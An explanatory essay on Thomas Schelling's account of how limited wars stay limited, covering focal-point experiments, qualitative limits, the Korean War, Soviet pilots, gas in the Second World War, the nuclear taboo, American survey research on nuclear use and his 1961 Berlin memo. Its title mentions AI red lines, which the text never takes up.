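# Thomas Schelling on how limited wars stay limited, and the use of his argument for AI red lines

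## How adversaries can agree on limits without talking

In a limited war, each side holds back force it could use, on condition that the other does the same. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shared the 2005 Nobel prize, gave the best-known account of how enemies settle on such conditions. He worked it out in the 1950s, when American strategy rested on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. That threat was hard to believe as a response to a small or distant attack, because carrying it out could bring the same destruction on the United States. So it mattered a good deal whether a war between nuclear powers could stay below that level of destruction, and what would keep it there.

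In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argues that limits require agreement, or at least mutual recognition, which is hard to reach in war. Communication breaks down, each side may worry that an offer to negotiate will look too eager, and neither has much reason to trust the other's promises. One side may not even want limits in advance, because fear of an unlimited war keeps the other cautious. Schelling thought enemies could still agree on limits through tacit bargaining, which means reaching an understanding through actions and expectations, with little or no explicit communication. Much of his chapter on limited war uses puzzles to try to show that this is possible.

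### Meeting in New York

Two people must meet in New York City on a certain day. They haven't agreed on a place or hour and can't communicate. Schelling gave this problem to an informal sample of people in New Haven, Connecticut. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

Grand Central is a focal point, an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. The other person will go wherever he expects you to expect him, so working out where he likes to be doesn't help. Both people need a feature of the situation that each can be confident the other has noticed. One of Schelling's number puzzles illustrates this. People asked to pick any positive number tend to pick 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When he asked people to pick the same number as everyone else, the most common answer was 1, which two-fifths of them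 gave. It is easier to converge on than a favourite number because there is only one smallest positive number.

Enemies have a harder problem, because they prefer different outcomes but both lose if they fail to coordinate. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game. In his simplest example, A and B each name heads or tails without talking. If both name heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both name tails, A gets $2 and B gets $3. If they differ, neither gets anything.

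B would prefer that both name tails, but 15 of 22 B's named heads, as did 16 of 22 A's. Those B's were right to do so, because against these A's, heads earned a B $1.45 on average and tails only 82 cents.

The effect is real but not large. If every A met every B, 58% of the pairs would match, against 50% for people tossing coins. In the version without conflict, where any match won both players a prize, 36 of 42 people named heads, which would produce a match about 75% of the time. Conflict of interest had therefore already reduced matching in Schelling's own sample. Only the A players gained over coin tossing, which would have earned each player $1.25 on average. The average A would collect $1.66, and the average B would still collect $1.25.

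*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson 2009) gives an example that shows why a player would accept an arbitrary rule that favours the other. Two people want the same thing, worth 9. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. If both defer, neither gets anything. The game has two stable outcomes, one for each possible owner, and nothing in the payoffs favours either. Without some cue, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) in which both players use the same strategy has each claiming with probability 9/10. They then fight 81% of the time, and each can expect 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0, because the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains. Any shared understanding about who owns the thing, however arbitrary, gives one player 9 and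 the other 0, which is no worse than he could expect without it.

### Two commanders and a river

Schelling's closest model of a war uses a map with a river, several roads and some buildings. Two opposing commanders each want as much of the land as they can get, but they also want to avoid an armed clash. Without communicating, each draws a line on the map for his troops to occupy and orders them to fight if they meet opposition. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and also if the lines leave an appreciable gap, because the gap makes the position unstable. The commanders avoid a clash only if they draw the same line, or very nearly the same one.

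Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line along the river, and so did 14 of the 21 who played the other. The remaining 15 people drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 possible pairs (8 × 7) among them, only one would have avoided a clash.

A commander on the first side who draws the river matches 14 of his 21 possible opponents, a chance of about 67%. The eight on his side who drew something else have 8 × 21 = 168 possible pairings, of which only one is a match, a chance of about 0.6%. A commander may be right that the river gives the enemy the better land, but that doesn't help him, because the enemy is very unlikely to match any other line he draws.

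By the same figures, only 197 of the 462 possible pairings, or 43%, avoid a clash. The rest would have ended in fighting, even though the map had a conspicuous river and both sides wanted peace. The river was by far the best choice available, but choosing it did not reliably prevent a clash.

The commanders could agree on the river more easily than on a road because there was only one river. The many roads offered more ways to divide the land evenly, but a commander who settled on "a road" still had to guess which one. Schelling found the same thing when he asked people to find each other on a map with one house and many crossroads. The 11 who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads.

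Extra information can obscure a focal point. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to agree, without talking, on how to split a $25 tax. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, which were arguably relevant to a fair tax, most chose an equal split instead.

A single unanswered proposal can create a focal point. Schelling had players choose among five letters, with prizes only if both chose the same one. One player proposed R, the letter that paid him the most, just before the organiser cut off communication. Eight of the nine people who received this proposal chose R, although it paid them $2 and another letter would have paid $5. Schelling drew the lesson that in war, one side can sometimes establish a limit by announcing it, even if the other never replies, as long as the message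 gets through and there is no rival proposal.

These were questionnaires with a few dozen respondents, and Schelling called the sample unscientific. He thought the exercise helped show where to look for the terms of a limited war, but gave no new reason to think limited war probable.

### Later experiments

Schelling's New York example applies to war only if focal points still help people coordinate when they want different things. Economists have since tested this premise with better controls, and their results have weakened it.

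Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, in the web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points is Limited*, reproduce the instructions for one of their 2008 games, in which people imagined a match with a University of Chicago student and a choice between two Chicago skyscrapers. They also ran a plainer game with two options called X and Y, where X is the more obvious choice. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a review of this research, give the results:

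| Prizes to the two players if they match | Share choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

In the unequal games, one player got the larger prize if they matched on X, and the other got it if they matched on Y. A difference of ten cents was enough to make players match less often than if they had tossed coins. When the difference was that small, people on each side tended to choose the option that paid the *other* player more, so they failed to match. With larger differences, most people on each side chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches.

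Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes improve coordination by running similar games with all the prizes cut to a tenth and with all of them tripled. Larger prizes improved coordination when the two players' prizes were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. Even the largest prizes were far smaller than the stakes in a war, so the results may not apply there.

Schelling's argument gets more support from experiments in which the players have something to divide. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) placed two players at opposite sides of a grid, with discs worth money between them. Each player privately claims discs. If no disc has two claimants, both keep what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. The obvious cue is distance, which suggests that each player should claim the nearer disc. With two discs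 of equal value, one near each player, pairs could expect to earn 84% of the available money, against 47% when the layout gave no such cue. With discs worth £6 and £5, they could expect 65% with the cue and 49% without it. At £8 and £3 the figures were 51% and 46%, and at £10 and £1 the cue made no reliable difference.

So the focal point still worked when the conflict of interest was mild, but it worked less well as the conflict grew. It did better here than the letter X did, and a likely reason is that the letter has no connection with who should get what, whereas a disc lying next to a player looks as though it belongs to him. A river between two armies is more like the disc than the letter in this respect.

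When prizes are unequal, the players prefer different outcomes and one of them ends up with less than the other. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The pizza night game*, separated these two effects with a game in which one player does better wherever they meet, so the outcome is unequal but the players have no reason to disagree about where to meet. An example is a couple choosing between two pizzerias, where she will enjoy the meal more than he will in either. They ran the game on the same kind of grid with 200 students at the University of East Anglia. With the distance cue present, random pairs coordinated 80% of the time when the prizes were equal, 73% of the time when one player did better regardless, and 51% of the time when each preferred a different disc. Conflicting preferences therefore reduced coordination much more than inequality alone did.

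This affects how far the laboratory results apply to limits in war. In a two-option game, a player who dislikes the obvious option has only one alternative, which he prefers, and his opponent knows he might choose it. A commander who dislikes the river as a limit has countless alternatives, none of which his opponent can guess. The experiments are therefore a reason for caution about cases where two conspicuous limits compete and each side favours a different one. Where only one limit stands out, the river map, though informal, is probably the better guide.

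Being unique does not always make an option a focal point, however. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) paid students $5 for matching a partner's choice from a set of three. Given two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. Given Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Tianjin, only 22% chose Tianjin, and the rest split almost evenly between the two presidents. The famous names distracted them from the odd one out, which 80% of another group identified when asked to. Schelling had supposed that people would notice that two equally prominent candidates cannot settle the choice and would discard both, but often they don't. The river on his map was conspicuous as well as unique, so his own results don't show how much uniqueness alone influenced people's choices.

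Governments differ from these players in ways that could make focal points either more or less effective. They decide in committees, and Isoni and colleagues cite an experiment by Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng in which two people deciding together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in prizes was small. Governments at war can also usually exchange some messages. In a 2014 version of the disc experiment, the players could watch and answer each other's claims for 90 seconds. They mostly divided all the money, as equally as they could, and distance affected only who got the larger share when several equally good splits were available. In their review, Isoni and colleagues count this against Schelling, who had expected the same cues to work in open negotiation, although he had also written that they would be weaker there.

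Enemies may also come from societies where people notice different things. The review describes an experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing with players from India and the United States, who could match on an equal division or on either of two unequal ones. The Indian players were more willing to follow a prompt when the experimenters drew attention to an unequal division, while the Americans responded more strongly when the prompt pointed to the equal one. Two governments that both want a limit could each choose one that seems obvious to them and end up with different limits.

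## Why a limit must differ in kind and not only in degree

Two governments that want to limit a war need a limit that both would pick without discussing it. Schelling concluded that it has to be a qualitative limit, one that differs in kind from the alternatives, as "no gas" does, and not only by amount, as "a little gas" differs from "a little more". His reasoning comes down to five steps:

1. Both sides would rather fight under some limit than under none, even if they disagree about which.
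2. Each side keeps to a limit only where it expects the other to keep to it too.
3. If the possible limits lie along a continuum, such as miles advanced or bombs dropped, neither side has a reason to expect the other to stop at one point and not at the next.
4. So a limit that lasts must be simple enough for actions alone to convey. It must be discrete, so that a side has either crossed it or not, and unique, so that no similar limit competes with it.
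5. Breaking such a limit is costly even for the side that dislikes it, because the two sides may not find a new one in time to stop the war from widening.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about continua, which Schelling illustrated with haggling. A bargainer who has been demanding 60% can drop to 50% and hold firm there. If he drops to 49%, the other side will assume he will keep dropping. The extra percentage point is worth little in itself, but by giving it up he loses his reason for stopping, since any argument for 49% works about as well for 48%.

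Troops who retreat to a river are like the bargainer at 50%. Both armies expect them to make a stand there, and if they retreat any further, they have no obvious place to make the next one. The attacker can also push them back to the river without seeming to demand unlimited retreat.

Schelling's argument allows some numerical limits, such as fifty per cent, but numbers that look much like their neighbours make poor limits. He thought American aid to the French war in Indochina had a recognisable limit because it consisted of equipment and no people. If the United States had added air support, others could have recognised a new limit of air support but no ground troops. A limit on the number of ground troops would have been much harder to convey, because a government that sends some soldiers gives little indication of how many more it will send.

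### When the parties can talk

Schelling thought that governments would be drawn to conspicuous numbers even when they can talk to each other. In most bargains, each side would accept any of a range of outcomes rather than have no agreement, and each knows this about the other. Whatever one side proposes within that range, the other can hope to get a little more by holding out. The bargaining ends only at a point from which neither expects the other to retreat, and talking doesn't by itself create such a point.

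Some of Schelling's evidence came from a puzzle in which two people, unable to communicate, each wrote down how much of $100 they claimed. If the claims added up to no more than $100, each got what they had claimed. Otherwise both got nothing. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50. In open bargaining, people might split money evenly because it seems fair or because they are equally strong. The result suggests that an even split would attract them anyway, because it is the one division each can expect the other to think of.

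Schelling also pointed to real negotiations. Soon after the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil-royalty agreements set equal shares, and contributions to UNRRA, a United Nations relief agency, were set at 1% of national product. These examples are weaker evidence. Schelling acknowledged that the United States had wanted the 1% formula, so American influence may explain it just as well. In the later disc experiments with open negotiation, such cues also mattered less than he had expected.

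People can settle on a conspicuous outcome even when it is unfair to one side. In another of Schelling's puzzles, a man has lost $16 and must agree on a reward with the finder before either can have any of it. The owner offers $2 and the finder demands half. After an argument, each has to write down a final claim, and they lose the money if the claims add up to more than $16. Just before they write, a mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All eight owners and all seven finders in his sample claimed those amounts.

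A government that dislikes the obvious limit in a war is in much the same position as the finder, or as a commander on the river map who wanted a different line. Schelling inferred that much of the skill in bargaining lies in influencing, before it starts, which outcome will look obvious.

### Gas in the Second World War

The main European powers had poison gas in the Second World War and did not use it against each other in battle. Schelling thought "no gas" was almost the only limit they could have reached without negotiating. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer to both sides. But each would have raised questions about what it allowed, and a failed first attempt to settle on a rule might have ruined the chance of any limit. All the European belligerents had signed the Geneva Protocol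 of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but in *Arms and Influence* Schelling (1966) denied that this explained their restraint. He thought that the protocol gave them a rule they could keep if they chose, and that the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it.

A simpler explanation is that gas had little military use. Soldiers had masks, the wind could blow the gas back, and each gas shell replaced an explosive shell, which worked in any weather. On this account, the armies gave up little by not using it and needed no understanding with the enemy.

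Gas was not very useful, which probably made the limit easier to keep, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Armies sometimes use inefficient weapons when conditions suit them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937, against opponents who had little ability to retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered a good deal in Europe. It is harder to say how much the simplicity of "no gas" mattered, because fear of retaliation might have been enough on its own.

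### The limits of the Korean War

Korea is a better test, because the two sides fought a large war there for three years and held back in several ways at once. The war began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that divided them. A United Nations force led by the United States came to the South's defence, and China entered on the North's side that autumn. Schelling lists these restraints:

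- The United States did not use nuclear weapons. It did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, or anywhere else in China.
- The other side did not bomb anything in South Korea, including the vital area around Pusan. It did not attack American bases in Japan, and it attacked American ships at sea only with shore batteries.

The fighting within these limits was about as intense as in the world wars. The restraints fit Schelling's argument well, since they concern kinds of weapon, whole countries and types of target, not amounts. The Yalu was distinctive as both a river and a national border. But Schelling developed his theory after the war and partly with Korea in mind, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

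The ground war fits less well. Both sides crossed the 38th parallel within four months, North Korea in June and the UN forces in October. The UN forces then advanced past the peninsula's narrow waist towards the Yalu. Schelling considered the waist a strong candidate for a stopping place because it offered a shorter line to defend, and an army that advanced to it would not necessarily have seemed determined to go further. So neither of these conspicuous lines stopped an army that was winning.

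Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, note that China had warned unambiguously that it would intervene, and that the UN forces crossed the parallel because they thought Chinese intervention unlikely. If they expected to take all of North Korea without a wider war, they had little reason to want a territorial limit. One can therefore defend Schelling by saying that his first premise, that both sides prefer some limit to none, did not hold in October 1950. But this defence makes the line's conspicuousness a poor guide to whether it would hold, because an observer would have needed to know what UN leaders believed about China.

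China's entry into the Korean War raises a further difficulty. Schelling distinguishes two reasons for one side to respond when the other steps up a war. Its military position may have worsened, or it may want to punish a broken rule. He attributed China's entry mainly to the first, the tactical need to keep the Americans from conquering all of Korea. He saw no sudden change in American conduct that had released China from an obligation to stay out. The political scientist Dan Reiter describes China's position similarly in his review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard 2020). By October 1950 China could achieve its aims only by intervening massively and openly, even though this risked American attacks on Chinese territory.

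So on Schelling's own account, the largest escalation of the war was not a response to a broken limit. China's warnings allow another reading, in which its government did see the advance north as a new stage of the war. Even then, the parallel did not function as a threshold, because a threshold is a recognised limit whose crossing *both* sides would see as a new stage of the conflict.

China's armies drove the UN forces back south, and the front eventually settled near the parallel. Schelling took this as a sign of the parallel's power as a focal point for a stalemate, although two evenly matched armies might have stopped there anyway. He also warned that once the rules break, the two sides may not find new ones in time. In Korea, however, the limits on bombing held even after the limits on the ground failed. The United States still did not bomb China, even while Chinese armies were fighting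 its own in Korea.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

One of the limits that seemed to hold was broken for most of the war. John Schuessler recounts in his review for Goddard that the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war and operate anti-aircraft defences. They took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953, and Soviet records credit them with 1,097 enemy aircraft. The pilots wore Chinese uniforms, but the Americans could hear them speaking Russian over the radio, as the historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks. The American government also kept the secret and, according to Lawfare, released the intelligence documents about half a century later.

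In 1966 Schelling discussed a belief that battle between organised Soviet and American troops would amount to general war. He doubted that even a strong belief could have made this true. Soviet and American pilots had already fought over Korea without a general war.

The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), and later in his book *Secret Wars*, that both governments kept quiet because they feared escalation. A public battle between Soviet and American pilots would have led people at home to demand retaliation. Secrecy avoided those demands and let each government see that the other still wanted a limited war. Weathersby similarly writes that President Truman kept quiet to avoid a domestic outcry.

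If Carson is right, Schelling's second premise is too strict. The United States knew that the Soviet Union was fighting and still did not bomb across the Yalu. A government may keep to a limit as long as the other side doesn't break it openly. Schelling's puzzle couldn't have revealed this, because its two commanders had no public to answer to.

Carson tested his explanation on 16 interventions in four wars, and by Schuessler's account it fit 12 of them. The critics in Goddard's roundtable accept much of it but question how widely it applies. Schuessler suspects that the moderate stakes in these wars partly explain the great powers' behaviour, because they could tolerate losing. He would not expect the same behaviour in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks suggests that autocracies may be more willing to take risks and better at keeping secrets, so the type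 of government might explain part of the pattern. Carson replied that the risk of escalation also depends on what opponents and third parties do.

### Small steps

A side that wants to get past a limit can also wear it away gradually. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling calls this "salami tactics". His example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, which isn't really going in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Soon he is wading, then going a little deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

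Governments do the same thing when they send a patrol across a border, call it an accident if anyone objects, and send a larger one if nobody does. Schelling thought this works best where a continuous range of actions connects a small violation to a serious one, so that no single step seems to call for a response. This is a further reason to prefer qualitative limits, although the child found a way around "don't go in the water," which sounds like one. Schelling conceded that most commitments are ambiguous in their details, and that no government will start a war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across a border.

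Still, the tactic often fails. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba bit by bit until the United States would not tolerate any more. Schelling suggests that North Korea's invasion may also have begun as an incident that its planners hoped was too small to provoke an American response. He adds that a government can discourage small violations by occasionally overreacting to one, so that nobody can be sure which are safe. That may protect the limit, but it also makes war over a trivial violation more likely.

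Schelling counted the "volunteers" that communist countries sent to foreign wars as an example of erosion, because they made the other side's commitment look porous. Carson sees hidden participation as a way to keep a war limited. The Soviet pilots fit Carson's view better, since they fought for more than two years without eroding the American restraint on bombing China. Secrecy may have made the difference, because a violation that neither government acknowledges sets less of a precedent. The child's parents, by contrast, gave way a little each time they watched him go deeper into the water and did nothing.

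### Fear of escalation

Perhaps the conspicuous line has very little effect, and each side holds back only because it fears what the other would do next. Kilgour and Zagare's model of limited war shows how this could work. A Challenger starts a conflict, a Defender responds at the same level, and the Challenger then decides whether to escalate. In their numerical example, the Challenger's payoff is 40 if the conflict stays limited and 45 if the Challenger escalates and the Defender gives way. If the Defender escalates too, the payoff is 25 for a Challenger that would rather fight an all-out war than back down, and 0 for one that would rather back down.

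Let *q* be the probability that the Defender would escalate in turn. The tougher Challenger gains by escalating only if 45(1 − *q*) + 25*q* is more than 40, which requires *q* to be below 25%. For the other Challenger, *q* must be below about 11%. So even a modest chance of a violent reply can keep the war limited, and the calculation is the same whether the line is a river or a parallel.

But Kilgour and Zagare assume that there is a line and that both sides know whether anyone has crossed it. Without that line, the Challenger might not be able to tell a response at the same level from an escalation, and then it could not begin the calculation. Even if fear is why the two sides stop, the conspicuous line helps explain where they stop.

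*Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of crises between nuclear powers, makes a stronger case for fear. It describes four kinds of threshold that can keep a conventional attack limited: where it takes place, what it targets, how many and what types of forces it uses, and how long it lasts. Respecting these thresholds lowers the risk of nuclear war partly because a smaller, shorter operation is less likely to cause confusion that leads to an accidental or unauthorised launch. That would be true even if neither side saw anything special about the limit. The number of forces and the length of a campaign are also matters of degree, which Schelling thought made poor limits.

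The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a government can impose limits of degree on itself. It can cap the number of aircraft in an attack without the enemy learning the figure. The cap lowers the risk of an accident, but the enemy can't use it to judge how much restraint to expect. To show its restraint, the government needs a limit the enemy can recognise, and Schelling's argument for qualitative limits applies to that kind of limit.

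A good test of how much the line itself contributes would be a case in which a line was conspicuous but crossing it did not seem dangerous. The Yalu doesn't meet that condition, because bombing China would have been dangerous whether or not a river marked the border. The 38th parallel in October 1950 comes closer. Everyone knew where it was, UN leaders thought a Chinese response unlikely, and they crossed it. But North Korea had already crossed it in June, which may have made UN leaders feel less bound by it.

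## The line between nuclear and other weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. The power of nuclear weapons doesn't explain why this limit covers small ones. Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that by about 1960 a nuclear weapon could have a smaller yield than the largest conventional explosives. Some American planners thought such weapons should be free of any special restriction. They saw a small nuclear shell fired accurately at troops as just another kind of artillery.

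Schelling replied to this argument in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He agreed that the effects of nuclear weapons no longer gave much reason to treat them as a separate class. But he thought this had little to do with how limits in war arise and what gives them authority, because many limits that governments take seriously match no physical difference. Chinese and North Korean soldiers differ no more than nuclear and ordinary shells do, yet a war changes when soldiers of a new nationality join it. The Soviet border with Iran mattered even though the land a hundred miles north of it was much like the land a hundred miles south.

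An army stops at such a line because it fears the enemy's response, which depends partly on what the enemy would be accepting if he let the crossing pass. Schelling thought the same was true of nuclear weapons. Both sides expect that these weapons may go unused even where they would help. Nobody expects that of bows and arrows, which also kill people. In Schelling's words, "the authority is in the expectations themselves." Physical facts matter mainly because expectations can form around them.

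Schelling thought small nuclear weapons made any other line harder to find, while the planners saw them as a reason to drop the existing one. Nuclear weapons came in so many sizes, and armies could deliver them in so many ways, that a rule allowing some of them would raise as many questions as a rule allowing some gas. In *Arms and Influence* he asks why a side that had used ten nuclear weapons would not use eleven, or a hundred. If a side may destroy the bridge over the Yalu because that target is unique, it will soon find another almost as tempting.

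### A prize for naming the same limit

Schelling proposed an exercise to illustrate this. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They can restrict the size of the weapons, the targets, who may use them or anything else, or choose a complete ban or no limit at all. As in his other puzzles, they win a prize only if everyone writes the same thing, whether or not the limit is a good one.

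Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, all-or-none limits would match others, and that people who chose other limits would match few or none. He gave no results and wrote that the exercise would not prove which limits could last.

Even if the prediction is right, the exercise might not favour non-use, because "no limits at all" is as simple as "no nuclear weapons", and the players could win the prize by all choosing the first. The players also don't care which limit they match on. A government losing a war would, and that would probably make matching harder, as unequal prizes did in the experiments. So something besides simplicity has to favour non-use, and in Schelling's account it is precedent.

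### How governments strengthen or weaken the line

If the line consists of expectations, governments can change it by what they say and do. Schelling thought an agreement to suspend nuclear tests would probably strengthen it, and that even long discussions of one might. He thought governments could weaken it by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth, especially in poor countries, or by training friendly troops there with real nuclear explosions. He advised any government that wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons to start weakening the line early, so that its enemy would not take the first use as a rejection of every limit.

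Schelling doubted that a government could cross the line once and rely on it again afterwards, because neither side could be as confident that the other would abstain from nuclear weapons in the next war. The precedent might matter more than the battle. His example was Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. He thought that if the United States used nuclear weapons to defend it, Americans should worry less about who ended up with the island than about the pattern they were setting for later nuclear wars. China and the Soviet Union would also be thinking about that pattern, and might reply with nuclear weapons even if this did not help an invasion, because they would not want to accept an inferior nuclear role.

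In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes the Korean War as the decisive precedent. If the United States had used nuclear weapons there as a matter of course, people would have expected them in later wars. He adds that if the American government had wanted to be free to use them in later wars, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need.

This explains why non-use in Korea mattered later, but not why the United States held back at the time, when there was hardly a tradition to protect. In his lecture, Schelling could not recall the government or the public worrying much about spoiling one. One other pressure came from Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, who flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use the bomb. Dingman, in *Atomic Diplomacy During the Korean War*, recounts that in 1956 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary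 of state, claimed to have warned China that the United States would use nuclear weapons unless peace talks made rapid progress. Dulles inferred that the threat had worked, but Schelling considered the effect of any such threat unclear.

### The record after Korea

Dulles tried to get rid of the line. Drawing on a history by McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, Schelling recounts that Dulles told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the government should break down the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. That October he said it must somehow "remove the taboo". Eisenhower soon approved a policy that nuclear weapons were as available as other munitions. In 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet.

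Eisenhower never used nuclear weapons. His administration discussed using atomic bombs at Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces besieged the French in 1954, and it conspicuously shipped nuclear artillery to Taiwan during a crisis over Quemoy. Schelling suspected that Eisenhower might have authorised its use against an invasion fleet, but China never sent one, so the crisis doesn't show that the line would have held. Dulles's complaints about the line are better evidence that it existed, since he would have had little reason to attack a restraint that had no effect.

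By 1964 the years without nuclear use had themselves become an argument against using nuclear weapons. President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another, and said that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling thought Johnson was treating those years as an investment that a single use would throw away.

Schelling also pointed to the two superpowers' military preparations. The Kennedy administration campaigned for larger conventional forces in Europe so that NATO would depend less on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet their government spent heavily on aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear. Schelling called this arms control that neither side acknowledged. The spending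 suggests that Soviet leaders thought a non-nuclear war possible, but fear of nuclear retaliation could have led them to prepare for one even without a tradition against using nuclear weapons.

Fear of retaliation does less to explain reactions to some peacetime proposals. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw American arms-control and energy experts reject the idea unanimously and without argument. As far as he could tell, they felt that even useful nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

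### Convention, moral taboo or fear

Schelling regarded non-use as a convention. Governments treat nuclear weapons as different because they expect others to, and they have reason to protect a precedent that benefits them. He also used the term "nuclear taboo", which means the widely shared expectation that nuclear weapons will not be used. Some people hold it as a moral rule. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald emphasises this moral element, arguing that first use has become so stigmatised that it resembles a taboo in the ordinary sense. *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (Washington Monthly, 2011) points out that people who hold a real taboo should not abandon it easily when the benefits of breaking it grow. A convention, by contrast, may give way if a government decides that the benefits outweigh the damage to the precedent.

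A third explanation for nuclear restraint is that governments fear retaliation and that, where they don't, nuclear weapons may have had little military use. Schelling accepted that fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from using nuclear weapons on each other. But in all the wars he reviewed, including Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and the Falklands, the opponent against whom they might have been used had no nuclear weapons.

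That doesn't rule out deterrence, because some of those opponents had nuclear-armed allies, such as the Soviet Union for China and North Korea. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is a better case for Schelling, since nuclear retaliation on behalf of the Afghan resistance was very unlikely. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating defeat, and Schelling never heard any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons. However, scattered guerrillas were poor targets for them. Schelling said that nobody had ever doubted the military effectiveness of nuclear weapons, which seems too strong for a war of that kind. There were few clear cases in which a nuclear weapon would have been both useful and safe to use, so the history doesn't distinguish the three explanations very well.

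Surveys can create such cases artificially. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about nuclear and conventional strikes in hypothetical situations, including the discovery of an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they were more likely than conventional weapons to destroy the target. Press said in Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* that the team had expected a strong aversion and had designed the study to find out how large a military advantage would overcome it, but a very small one was enough.

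Sagan and Valentino published a second experiment in 2017, with a scenario modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons*, they surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. The respondents imagined a war with Iran in which the United States could either continue a ground invasion, at a cost of about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to end the war with a nuclear strike on civilians. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives these results:

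| Iranian civilians killed by the nuclear strike | Share who preferred the strike to continuing the invasion |
| --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 55.6% |
| 2 million | 47.7% |

About 59% of respondents would have supported a president who ordered the strike, at either death toll. Somewhat more people preferred a conventional attack that killed 100,000 civilians than a nuclear one that killed the same number, so the kind of weapon made some difference, but not enough to rule out nuclear use. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a more recent study that used the Iran scenario, again found that a substantial share of respondents supported a nuclear strike.

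The reasons people gave for opposing nuclear use are closer to Schelling's account than to Tannenwald's. In the 2013 study, opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (Sagan and Valentino, 2025) tested which arguments change people's minds when they also hear the other side. Warnings about precedent reduced support for nuclear use the most, and still did so after people heard counterarguments. Moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account of the work by CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford.

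These results are evidence against a strong moral taboo among the American public. They are weaker evidence about presidents and their advisers, who were the main subject of earlier research on the taboo. Leaders may feel an inhibition that survey respondents don't, because they would have to give the order. They may also consider what the public would accept. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. Public support made them significantly more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons.

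### Schelling's plan for Berlin

Schelling valued the tradition of not using nuclear weapons, but in 1961 he advised President Kennedy on how to use them. The Soviet Union was threatening the Western position in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany, and the United States and its allies could not expect to win a conventional battle there. In a memo that July, quoted in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026), Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining." He said it should choose targets for the message their destruction would send to Soviet leaders, and measure success by how well it managed the risk of general war. Kennedy read the memo, and Bundy noted that it had deeply impressed him.

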